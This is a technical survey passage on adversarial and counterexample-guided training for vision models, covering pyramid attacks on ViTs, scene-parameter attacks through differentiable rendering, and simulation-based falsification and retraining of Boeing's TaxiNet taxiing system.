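Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp can't be applied to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. Their attack adds together changes at three scales: one value for each 32 × 32 square of pixels, one for each 16 × 16 square, and one for each pixel. The limit on these changes is 6/255 for single pixels and 20 times that for the largest squares, so the attack can greatly change the brightness and colour of whole regions while leaving the object recognisable. The term "adversarial example" usually implies a slight change, so it fits many of these images only loosely.

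With ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.9% to 81.7%. Errors on ImageNet-C fell from 52.5 to 45.0, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 17.5% to 23.0%. Training with an attack on single pixels alone gave 80.4% accuracy on ordinary images.

Herrmann and colleagues also tested random changes with the same structure, a control that Xie and colleagues lacked. Random pixel changes gave 79.7% accuracy and random pyramid changes 80.1%, so nearly all the gain came from aiming the changes at the network's weaknesses.

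The result also depended on dropout, a common technique in transformer training that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same parts for a clean image and its attacked version. Without dropout on the attacked images, accuracy was 79.4%, below the ordinary baseline.

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, found a smaller benefit with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16. With weak augmentation, pyramid attacks raised accuracy from 72.9% to at most 74.8%, while training time rose from 12.7 hours to 75.4. Stronger ordinary augmentation alone raised accuracy to 79.9% without lengthening training. Adding pyramid attacks then gained only another 0.3 points, even though the baseline was about as accurate as Herrmann and colleagues' larger network. When a training set is weakly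 augmented, it therefore makes sense to improve the augmentation first.

Chiang and colleagues then replaced the separate attack on each image with one pattern for the whole dataset, which they updated throughout training. Training took 26.6 hours, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points, a slightly larger gain than with the full method, although the shared pattern fooled the network far less often. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to require an actual counterexample for each image. The method also needed clean images. Without them, accuracy fell 1.8 points below the baseline.

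### Noise, blur and other common corruptions

The gains on ImageNet-C are surprising, because fog or blur changes an image far more than these attacks do. Earlier, however, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training could make networks much worse on corrupted images, especially those with fog or low contrast.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) argues that such tests used networks trained against attacks that were too strong. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 scored 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255. Training with the smaller budget lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.1% to 93.3%. AdvProp did slightly better,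 with 82.9% on corrupted images and 94.7% on clean ones, but here it too lost a little clean accuracy compared with ordinary training.

The improvement was much smaller on larger photographs. On a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.7% when the change to each pixel was limited, and to 48.4% when the total change was limited instead.

Ordinary augmentation is again a strong alternative to adversarial examples. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, reached 86.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 95.0% on clean ones without any attack. Adding a term that rewards consistent answers raised accuracy on corrupted images to 88.6%, and adding a mild attack on the network's internal features raised it to 89.6%. In the RobustBench ranking for corrupted images, the best entries score 92.8% using other methods, while networks adversarially trained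 at 8/255 score between 76% and 83%. The ordinary network in that ranking scores lower, at 73.5%, but several of the adversarially trained networks are much larger, and some of those trained on extra data.

### Large pretrained models

With a still larger EfficientNet, AdvProp reached 85.5% on ImageNet, its best score and, in 2019, a record for a network trained without extra data. Networks pretrained on far larger collections have since passed 90%. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that such pretraining also makes networks more robust to unfamiliar images. Adversarial examples may therefore improve these networks less.

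The most direct evidence still comes from Herrmann and colleagues, who used pyramid attacks while pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. After further training on clean images, accuracy was 85.35%, compared with 84.42% without the attacks. This gain was about half the earlier one, but accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 6.7 points.

Recent studies mostly add adversarial training after pretraining to improve robustness. Their results for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, seem to show the familiar trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP identified 65.4% of flowers correctly before adversarial fine-tuning and between 27.8% and 48.0% after it, depending on the method. Some of that drop may come from fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, a small and quite different set of images, rather than from the attacks.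 *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reduces the drop by fine-tuning on web images and their captions, but still reports a trade-off at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

Adversarial training has also helped on other tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255 brought models closer to human judgements of which images look alike, even when the images were clean. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) used spectrograms, which are images of sound frequencies over time. They trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on outdoor soundscapes. Adversarial training raised the average score on unattacked recordings by up to a relative 10.5%. As with AdvProp on ImageNet-A,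 it helped when the test data differed from the training data.

Fine-tuning on a known corruption gives a narrower benefit. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), the "adversarial" images were blurred or noisy, with no search for the network's weaknesses. Training on blur improved accuracy on new blurred images, and training on noise improved accuracy on new noisy ones, but neither helped with the other corruption.

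## Gradient search over the settings of a rendered scene

Pixel attacks are fast, but they usually produce a faint pattern with no real-world cause. Dreossi and colleagues instead changed meaningful settings, such as a car's position, but had to find failures by trying different settings. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches by following the gradient back through the image to the scene's semantic parameters, such as the camera angle.

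### From the pixels back to the scene

A renderer computes which surface is visible at each pixel and what colour it has there. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes differentiable rendering as computing gradients of a function of the picture with respect to the shapes, materials, camera and lights. If that function is a network's loss, the gradient shows how to change the scene to make the network perform worse.

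The calculation uses the chain rule. Suppose a picture has three pixels, and the gradients of the loss with respect to their brightness are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01. Turning the car by one degree changes the pixels by +3, −4 and 0, so the loss rises by about 0.02 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.26. Raising a lamp by one centimetre changes them by +5, +2 and +1, and the loss rises by only 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.01. The network is therefore much more sensitive to the turn.

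The table compares an attack on pixels with an attack on the scene. Here *s* is the list of scene settings, *R*(*s*) is the picture rendered from them, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The matrix *J* records how much each pixel changes with each setting.

| | Pixel attack | Scene attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Smallest δ for which the answers on *x* + δ and *x* differ | Smallest π for which the answers on *R*(*s* + π) and *R*(*s*) differ |
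| One FGSM step | *x* + α · sign(*g*) | *s* + α · sign(*J*ᵀ*g*) |

In the example, *J*ᵀ*g* is (0.26, 0.01). FGSM uses only the signs, so it moves both settings by a full step, although the lamp hardly affects the loss. Each setting also needs its own step size α, because degrees and centimetres aren't comparable.

Edges make the gradient hard to compute. If a pixel shows only the surface at its centre, sliding a car sideways doesn't change the pixel's colour until the car's edge crosses that point, and then the colour jumps. The slope is zero everywhere else, so it doesn't show which way to move the car. If the pixel instead shows an average over its area, a car that covers 30% of it contributes 30% of the colour, and the colour changes smoothly as the car moves. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, describes renderers that blur edges for this reason. According to *Advances in Neural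 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), others keep the picture sharp and use an approximate gradient, or estimate the gradient by sampling light paths.

### Five steps of gradient search against five guesses

Jain and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older image classifier, on rendered 3D models from 12 ShapeNet categories, including aeroplanes, buses and helmets. The attacks could change the camera angle and the positions of the points that define the object's shape. They adapted three pixel attacks: FGSM applied repeatedly, a variant of PGD that uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against its effect on the classifier's answer. They compared these with random and Halton sampling of the camera angle. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on 3,670 test pictures.

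| Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.5 |
| Repeated FGSM | 52.9 |
| PGD variant | 65.7 |
| Random sampling, up to 43° | 58.2 |
| Halton sampling, up to 43° | 27.4 |
| Random sampling, up to 17° | 83.0 |
| Halton sampling, up to 17° | 75.7 |

Changing the camera angle lowered accuracy the most. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy fell to 54.3% when only the angle changed and to 89.2% when only the shape changed. Changes in lighting had no effect. The failures also varied by category. VGG-16 classified 96.9% of the buses correctly before the attacks and none of them afterwards.

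Halton sampling over the wide range found the most failures. Jain and colleagues call it inefficient because it tries five scenes for each picture and keeps the one on which the network is most confidently wrong. By their count, it needs about five times as many trials per counterexample as a gradient attack. But each gradient attack takes five steps, and every step renders the scene and computes a gradient through both the network and the renderer. The two methods therefore render about the same number of pictures per counterexample, and a gradient step takes more computation than trying one sampled scene.

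Gradient search may have done worse because a camera angle consists of only a few numbers. Five spread-out guesses cover such a small space fairly well, whereas a gradient search explores only the path from its starting point. Gradients should help more when there are thousands of settings, such as the points of a detailed shape. For *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), Liu, Tao and colleagues built a renderer that can handle more than 100,000 variables. In their tests, changes to lighting or shape that followed the gradient fooled a classifier more often than random changes within the same limits.

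### Whether people still recognise the objects

A large turn of the camera can hide the features that identify an object, which may make the original label unfair. To check this, Jain and colleagues showed 15 counterexamples, alongside the original pictures, to 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants named the right object 98% of the time, so unrecognisable pictures don't explain the network's errors, though seeing the originals may have made the task easier.

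The participants also rated how realistic the changes looked, from 1 to 10. The median ratings averaged 6.67, so the pictures were plausible but not fully convincing.

The automatic measures FID and LPIPS are less useful here because they compare the altered pictures with the originals. A realistic view from a new angle can therefore score badly.

### Old counterexamples and new ones

Jain and colleagues retrained VGG-16 after replacing half of its training pictures with counterexamples from one of the attacks. They tested each retrained network on old counterexamples, made against the original network, and on new ones, made by attacking the retrained network itself. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on the old counterexamples, then on the new.

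| Attack used for training | Ordinary pictures | Carlini–Wagner | Repeated FGSM | PGD variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.0 | 95.0 → 87.9 | 94.2 → 88.4 | 95.9 → 91.8 |
| Repeated FGSM | 97.9 | 90.7 → 81.9 | 93.6 → 79.7 | 95.5 → 87.1 |
| PGD variant | 97.8 | 92.8 → 79.7 | 93.9 → 83.6 | 94.6 → 91.0 |

Robustness requires the network to give the right answer after any allowed change to the scene, so only the test with new counterexamples measures it. A network could learn to handle the camera angles from the first search and start failing at others, and testing it on the old counterexamples would not reveal this. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' robust network on CIFAR-10 was much more accurate on images made to fool a different network than on images made to fool it directly.

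VGG-16 became more robust, scoring 80% to 92% on new counterexamples, while the original network scored 48% to 69% on the same pictures. The test used only 232 pictures, so each score could be off by about 4 or 5 points, but the improvement is much larger.

Old counterexamples can be misleading, as the results for ResNet-50 show. After training on repeated-FGSM counterexamples, the network scored 93.8% on old counterexamples from the PGD variant but only 33.1% on new ones. The original ResNet-50 had scored 61.2% under that attack on the full test set, so retraining seems to have made it easier to fool. The paper nevertheless concludes that training against one method helps against all of them. Its baseline scores for this comparison are identical to VGG-16's, probably because of a copying error, but they don't change the result.

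VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly after retraining, from 98.6% to between 97.8% and 98.0%, or 22 to 29 more errors in 3,670 pictures. The original accuracy left little room for improvement. Jain and colleagues claim in their abstract and introduction that the counterexamples improve generalisation, but in their evaluation they say only that retraining does no harm, which is closer to the results.

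Retraining reduced performance on ordinary pictures much more for squeezeDet, which Jain and colleagues tested on virtual street scenes. Changing the cars' positions, directions and shapes together lowered its mean average precision from 99.4 to 65.9. Retraining raised this to 72.8 but lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 99.4 to 84.7.

### Retraining on random scenes as a control

Jain and colleagues base their claim that gradient search produces more informative training data on a measure they call information worth. They did not retrain a network on pictures from random or Halton sampling. Information worth is high when the network gives the same label to pictures from many different categories, and it gives less weight to pictures that differ greatly from the originals. Even by this measure, wide Halton sampling did best for VGG-16, scoring 1.11 against 0.96 for Carlini–Wagner.

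Liu and colleagues used random lighting as a control for adversarial lighting, which is chosen by the gradient. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 alone, with 100 added images rendered under random lighting, or with 100 rendered under adversarial lighting. They then tested it on 500 photographs of oranges taken in a laboratory under patterns of light from a projector. Average accuracy over five networks was 4.6% without rendered images, 40.4% with random lighting and 65.8% with adversarial lighting. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was about 77% in all three cases.

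Simply adding rendered pictures produced more than half of the gain, and following the gradient added another 25 points. The result is promising, but the test covers only one kind of object in one laboratory.

### Failures that carry over to another network

Counterexamples made against VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50, which scored between 58.8% and 71.6% on them, compared with 99.7% on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues made 5,000 adversarial scenes against a ResNet and tested them on four other networks. The lighting changes fooled these networks between 43.5% of the time (DenseNet) and 81.2% of the time (AlexNet), and the shape changes fooled them between 40.1% and 71.1% of the time.

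This suggests that the search often finds scenes that are hard for many networks, perhaps because their training pictures rarely show objects that way. An engineer could use one set of counterexamples to improve several networks. But some failures are specific to one network. ResNet-50 correctly classified 83% to 91% of the bus pictures on which VGG-16 failed completely. The street scenes made to fool squeezeDet lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv3, another detector, only from 91.3 to 87.5.

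### What a renderer can't change

Searching over scene settings allows much larger changes to an image than a pixel attack does. A car turned by 40° is still a car, although most of its pixels have changed. Engineers can also act on a failure described by its scene settings, for example by collecting more pictures of buses from the side.

The search can find only failures that the renderer can produce. Liu and colleagues' renderer assumes matt surfaces and light that travels straight from a distant source to the object and then to the camera, so the search can't reveal that a network fails on glare from a wet road. It also can't find failures caused by a dirty lens or electronic noise unless someone adds those effects to the renderer. Discrete choices, such as the model of a car, have no gradient for the search to follow.

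The search may also exploit faults in the renderer. *UniTexture* (2026), which attacks robot-control models by changing object textures, notes that gradients are useful only if the rendered object matches the model's actual input. In *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), Ruan, Liu and colleagues used image generators to turn and move objects in photographs. Their search often settled on distorted shapes, so they added a penalty for unnatural-looking images. Without such a check, retraining may teach a network to handle rendering errors instead of difficult views.

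### Newer renderers, often without the gradient

Several newer systems search over scene settings without sending gradients through the renderer. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used neural radiance fields, networks that learn an object's appearance from photographs and can render it from new angles. These networks are differentiable, but computing the gradient for a full picture takes a lot of memory. Because a viewpoint has only six settings, they estimated the gradient by trying nearby viewpoints.

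Their search produced *ImageNet-V+*, a test set of nearly 100,000 pictures. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) reports that training CLIP models to handle changes of viewpoint raised accuracy on this set by 16.6 to 22.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet also rose, by 1.3 to 2.1 points, which is better evidence of generalisation than Jain and colleagues' results. But ImageNet-V+ is a fixed set, so the gain doesn't show how the tuned models would do against a new search.

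In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) included both a new search and a control with random scenes. They trained small networks on simple rendered scenes with 13 to 69 settings. Most scenes in each batch came from searches that, like cross-entropy sampling, move towards the scenes on which the current network does worst. The researchers then attacked each finished network with six search methods, using a million scenes for each.

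Training with gradient search lowered the worst error found by a factor of 2.11 on average across four tasks, compared with training on the same number of random scenes. On the task of locating a person's joints, for example, the worst error fell from 742 to 389 millimetres, while the median error rose from 16 to 27. The method didn't always help much. On a task that involved estimating the slope of a surface, 2 of 15 networks still had a worst error above 40°, close to the average of 43° with random training.

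Gaussian splatting represents a recorded scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. The method is differentiable and fast enough to render in real time (*DefenseSplat*, 2026). In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) used it to put vehicles from recorded street scenes on a collision course with the camera car. A path planner chose the vehicles' routes and supplied a safe response for training. The added scenes are therefore dangerous by design, but not necessarily counterexamples for the network being trained.

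After training on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes, a driving network called SparseDrive collided in 28.2% of simulated tests, down from 52.7%. The tests used a different renderer, so the improvement did not come only from adapting to the look of the training pictures. However, the researchers chose the stage of training at which SparseDrive did best in closed-loop driving, which may exaggerate the gain. On ordinary recordings, the gap between its planned path and the human driver's after three seconds grew from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. For a second network, UniAD, the collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

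*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of dangerous scenes from that of rendered pictures in general by training control networks on ordinary scenes from the same Gaussian renderer. Compared with these controls, training on dangerous scenes lowered the rate of planned collisions on new dangerous scenes by a relative 8.6% to 12.5% (about 2 percentage points). When the networks drove in a simulator, all three did best with a training mixture that was 25% or 50% dangerous scenes, although that test had only ten scenarios.

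## An aircraft taxiing system tested as a whole

Most of the tests so far scored a network on separate pictures. But when a network steers a vehicle, each estimate affects where the vehicle goes and so what the next picture shows. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a complete system of this kind, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway.

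A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes pictures, and a neural network uses each one to estimate the cross-track error (the plane's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline). The network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. If the network always places the plane 1 metre too far to the right, the plane settles 1 metre to the left of the centreline, because that is where the estimated error is zero.

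The size of an error on one picture poorly predicts what the plane will do. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied another version of TaxiNet in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. From some starting positions, the plane taxied safely despite large network errors because the controller corrected its course. From others, it left the runway even though the errors were small.

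Driving models show the same gap. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained the model AutoVLA to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. On fixed pictures, the share of its plans that avoided a collision rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the model drove in simulation, its collision rate rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Further training on simulated drives reduced that rate to 12.3%.

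### A requirement with a margin

Boeing's main requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To get more varied tests, Fremont and colleagues often started the plane up to 8 metres to one side. They then gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. They wrote both requirements in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when:

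always: □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

eventually: ◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the size of the cross-track error in metres. The box means "at every moment from now on", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

A run either meets the requirement or doesn't, but a search works better with a number that shows how close the run came to failing. *Stochastic Local Search* credits Fainekos and Pappas with defining such a number for metric temporal logic. Its technical name is robustness, though it has nothing to do with robust accuracy. For the first requirement, the margin is the smallest value of 1.5 − CTE during the run. The second lets the plane choose when to start the clock, so its margin is

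max over *s* from 0 to 10 of [ min over *t* ≥ *s* of (1.5 − CTE at time *t*) ]

A later start leaves fewer moments to check, so the best choice of *s* is always 10. The margin is therefore 1.5 minus the largest error after the tenth second. A plane that strays at most 0.9 metres after that has a margin of 0.6. A negative margin means the plane failed, and its size shows by how much. A plane that drifts out to 2.1 metres has a margin of −0.6, and one that ends up 31.5 metres away has a margin of −30.

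### Steering a search with VerifAI

Fremont and colleagues ran their tests with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues released in 2019. The user describes the possible scenes, often as a Scenic program, and VerifAI picks settings and sends them to a simulator. A monitor computes the margin of each run, and VerifAI records the settings of failed runs in an error table.

Uniform and Halton sampling ignore the margins, but cross-entropy sampling and other active methods use them to choose the next settings. Suppose the margin is 0.8 at 9 am, 0.5 at 8 am and 0.1 at 7 am. All three runs pass, but an active search would try even earlier times and might soon find a failure.

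In one example from Dreossi and colleagues, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. Guided by the margin, the search found that the car's network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

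Searching for inputs that reduce a margin is still standard. It is the usual approach in the annual competition for falsification tools (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*), and *ScenicRules*, also from 2026, uses VerifAI to look for failures in driving scenarios. But the margin doesn't always guide the search well. *Stochastic Local Search* notes that most falsification methods often do badly when the margin jumps abruptly, and ATheNA, one of the competition's tools, lets engineers supplement the margin with their own score.

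Scenic programs originally defined a fixed distribution, which an active sampler couldn't change. Fremont and colleagues therefore extended the language so that a program can leave some values for VerifAI to set. They also connected VerifAI to X-Plane, a flight simulator that supplies the pictures and the aircraft's motion.

### More than 4,000 runs

The program for TaxiNet varied the plane's starting position and direction, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the rain, and the cloud type, with six options. The plane started anywhere along the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30° away from it.

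Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they didn't know where to expect gaps in the data. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated every experiment. All the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

Random sampling was enough to find failures without an active search. In more than 4,000 runs with random settings, TaxiNet met the "eventually" requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. In the remaining 36% or so, it strayed too far from the centreline but stayed on the runway. By comparison, random search had found about one squeezeDet failure in every hundred pictures.

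Proofs about taxiing systems, as opposed to tests, have required drastic simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that earlier work reduced the camera's 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale ones.

### Dim mornings, a crossing runway and a shadow

With only six settings, the researchers could find patterns by plotting the margin against each one. Three problems stood out.

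TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where margins fell to around −30. An airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures this crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

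The third problem, which was harder to explain, was that TaxiNet did badly under a clear sky between 2 and 3 pm, when the runway was bright and easy to see. It did very well at noon, so brightness wasn't the cause. Thick cloud made performance worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The researchers compared the pictures and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, though cloud made the shadow much fainter.

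To test this explanation, they fixed the plane's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the test in the simulator once with shadows and once without. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is much better evidence than a pattern in a plot, because only the shadows differed between the two runs. A photograph taken on a cloudy afternoon would also lack the shadow, but its light would be different too.

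The researchers didn't test the other two diagnoses this way, although the one about the crossing is hard to doubt. They ruled out tyre marks on the runway, which they had originally included, because the effect proved negligible.

### Replacing the network with the truth

A system failure could come from either the network or the controller. Fremont and colleagues therefore repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so they attributed all the failures to the network.

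The test shows that the controller does not fail when its information is correct, and that the requirement was achievable even for a plane that started 8 metres off. The network may not be the only part worth changing, though, because a different controller might cope better with wrong estimates.

Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, trained a second network to recognise pictures that tend to precede a failure, and had the plane slow down whenever that network detected one. The share of unsafe starting conditions fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, with no change to TaxiNet's own network.

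### Retraining on new pictures

For retraining, Fremont and colleagues first drew new settings from the same broad Scenic program and took one picture from each. They kept the training set size and all the training settings the same as before. For a second set, they used Halton sampling instead of random draws.

Neither set fixed the crossing, so a third set had more pictures of difficult stretches. Half of its pictures came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth, and 35% came from the first 400 metres, another weak spot. The other 15% came from the remaining 60% of the runway.

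| Training pictures | Met the requirement (%) | Left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2 | 9.1 |
| New, broad, random | 82 | 3.9 |
| New, broad, Halton | 83 | 0.6 |
| New, more from difficult stretches | 86 | 0.5 |

About 27 of the 31 points gained came from the broad random set, which did not target any particular failure. Since the number of pictures didn't change, the improvement must have come from their content. The new set also removed the differences between times of day, so the dim morning pictures had contained enough information, and TaxiNet had probably not trained on enough like them. The training pictures and the test runs came from the same program, with the same runway and simulator, so these scores don't show how well the new networks would do at another airport.

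The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance if each figure comes from about 4,000 runs. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be chance variation between runs, but it may not be due to Halton sampling. The paper reports only one network for each training set, and two networks trained on equally varied sets of pictures might differ this much by luck.

With the third set, the plane now rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway it did worse than with either broad set. The failure at the crossing may differ from the others in that more training pictures may not fix it. Where the markings are hidden, a single picture may not show where the centreline is. A system that remembered its previous position might get across more easily.

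### When adding failures made things worse

The appendix to the full version of the paper contains a more direct comparison. Fremont and colleagues took the network that had reached 82% and trained it for 20 more passes. In each run, they kept all the original training pictures and added 20% more from one of three sources.

The first source was the same broad program. The second was a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned by cross-entropy sampling. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing roughly 79% of its starting positions from 1,400 to 1,600 metres and 16% from 1,200 to 1,400 metres. VerifAI had thus located the crossing without being given its location. The third source was the broad program limited to the area around the crossing, from 1,350 to 1,550 metres.

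| Added pictures | Met the requirement (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 82 |
| Broad, random | 85 |
| From the learned failures | 82 |
| Crossing only | 73 |

Dreossi and colleagues' experiment with squeezeDet lacked this control. The taxiing network trained on extra crossing pictures did 12 points worse than the one trained on extra random pictures, and 9 points worse than before the extra training.

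This is partly because only about 7.5% of runs start in the 150 metres where the original TaxiNet veered off. Fixing all of them could raise the overall score by at most 7.5 points, while any damage elsewhere affects more than 90% of runs. The 9-point drop is also too large to have happened at the crossing alone, so the extra pictures must have made TaxiNet worse on ordinary runway. With a tolerance of 1.5 metres, a shift of only half a metre in the network's estimates is enough to turn a narrow pass into a failure.

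An excess of crossing pictures can't be the whole explanation, though. Pictures from between 1,350 and 1,550 metres made up 25% of the training set for the network that scored 73% (the sum of the original 10% and the added 20%, divided by 1.2). They also made up 25% of the set for the network that scored 86%, where half the pictures came from a 400-metre stretch that included these 200 metres. The network that scored 73% even had more pictures of the rest of the runway.

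The two sets differed in other ways. The better one also had many pictures of the approach to the crossing and of the start of the runway, and its network was trained from scratch, while the other was a finished network given extra training. Training programs often use validation pictures to choose the final weights. The better network's validation pictures came from the broad program, but the researchers also added crossing pictures to the worse network's validation set, which may have favoured weights that suited the crossing. Some of the difference in scores could also be due to chance, since each score again comes from one network.

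A useful further control would have been to add the same number of pictures from a different 200-metre stretch. If those had done as much harm, the cause would be the narrowness of the added set rather than the crossing. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* used this kind of control for camouflaged animals and found that targeting the extra images at the groups on which the model was most certain worked about as well as targeting the least certain groups. The study also shows that a few training runs can mislead. With three runs of each kind, models trained on targeted images scored 0.0050 higher than those trained on random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight runs, the difference was 0.0024, well within the noise.

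### Where targeted pictures do help

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained their version of TaxiNet on failures, with better results. They added pictures from unsafe starting conditions to the original training set, and the unsafe region shrank by 20%. On another airport's runway, the average error of its estimates fell by 10%, but some starting positions became less safe than before. They attribute this to forgetting and advise keeping a balance of safe and unsafe pictures. They didn't compare the failures with an equal number of random pictures, so the gain may come as much from the extra variety as from the failures.

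Forgetting is much worse when training drops all the old data. In *RECALL* (2026), a robot-control model trained only on new examples of recovering from mistakes succeeded in 28.4% of its tasks, compared with 72.4% when the old examples were kept. Fremont and colleagues kept all the old pictures, so forgetting on this scale is unlikely to explain their result.

The best evidence for targeting comes from Luo and colleagues, who compared it with random data. They divided their pedestrian scenes into four levels of difficulty and generated new training scenes in proportion to the failure rate at each level. For example, failure rates of 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give those levels 50%, 25%, 17% and 8% of the new scenes. A model called ReCogDrive avoided a collision in 75.1% of its plans after training on the targeted scenes, compared with about 69% after the same amount of training with equal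 shares or random choice. The 200 test scenes came from only 20 real locations, so the 6-point gap is promising but not decisive.

This targeting is much less concentrated than TaxiNet's learned distribution, which took about 95% of its images from a fifth of the runway. Luo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary driving data and copies of the same scenes without a pedestrian. When they left out those copies, ReCogDrive avoided collisions in 94.4% of its plans, but only by braking almost everywhere. In scenes with no pedestrian, its progress fell from 66.9% to 22.4% of normal, which a score based only on the targeted failures would have missed.

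*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* likewise reports that far fewer images had to be added when they were real images of scene types the detector handled poorly than when they were untargeted. However, the targeted images came from newly collected areas of Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, so they also broadened the training data.

Targeting therefore seems to work best as a moderate adjustment to a training set that is already broad. TaxiNet's original set was narrow, and replacing it with a broad one fixed most of the system's problems without anyone having to identify them. The counterexamples were more useful for diagnosis. The researchers used them to discover that the training set was inadequate, to find the shadow and the crossing, and to see which problems remained after retraining.

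Fremont and colleagues conclude that failing 14% of the time is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy. The figure doesn't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in normal use, because many runs started well off the centreline or at a sharp angle. To reduce the failure rate, they suggest repeating the cycle of testing and retraining, which they had completed only once, and trying a larger training set or a more complex network. The results in their appendix support using a larger training set, since none of their attempts to add targeted pictures to an existing set did better than simply generating more data.

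## Checking failures against real roads and real photographs

TaxiNet's failures all happened in a flight simulator. A failure found this way can turn out to be false, either because the real system handles the same situation correctly or because the test's reference answer is wrong. Wrong reference answers are still common in tests of recent models. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) collected 148,314 apparent failures of vision-language models, which take a picture and a text together. An automatic judge confirmed 81.7% of them. In most of the others (14.8% of the total), altering the picture or the text had changed the correct answer.

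### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

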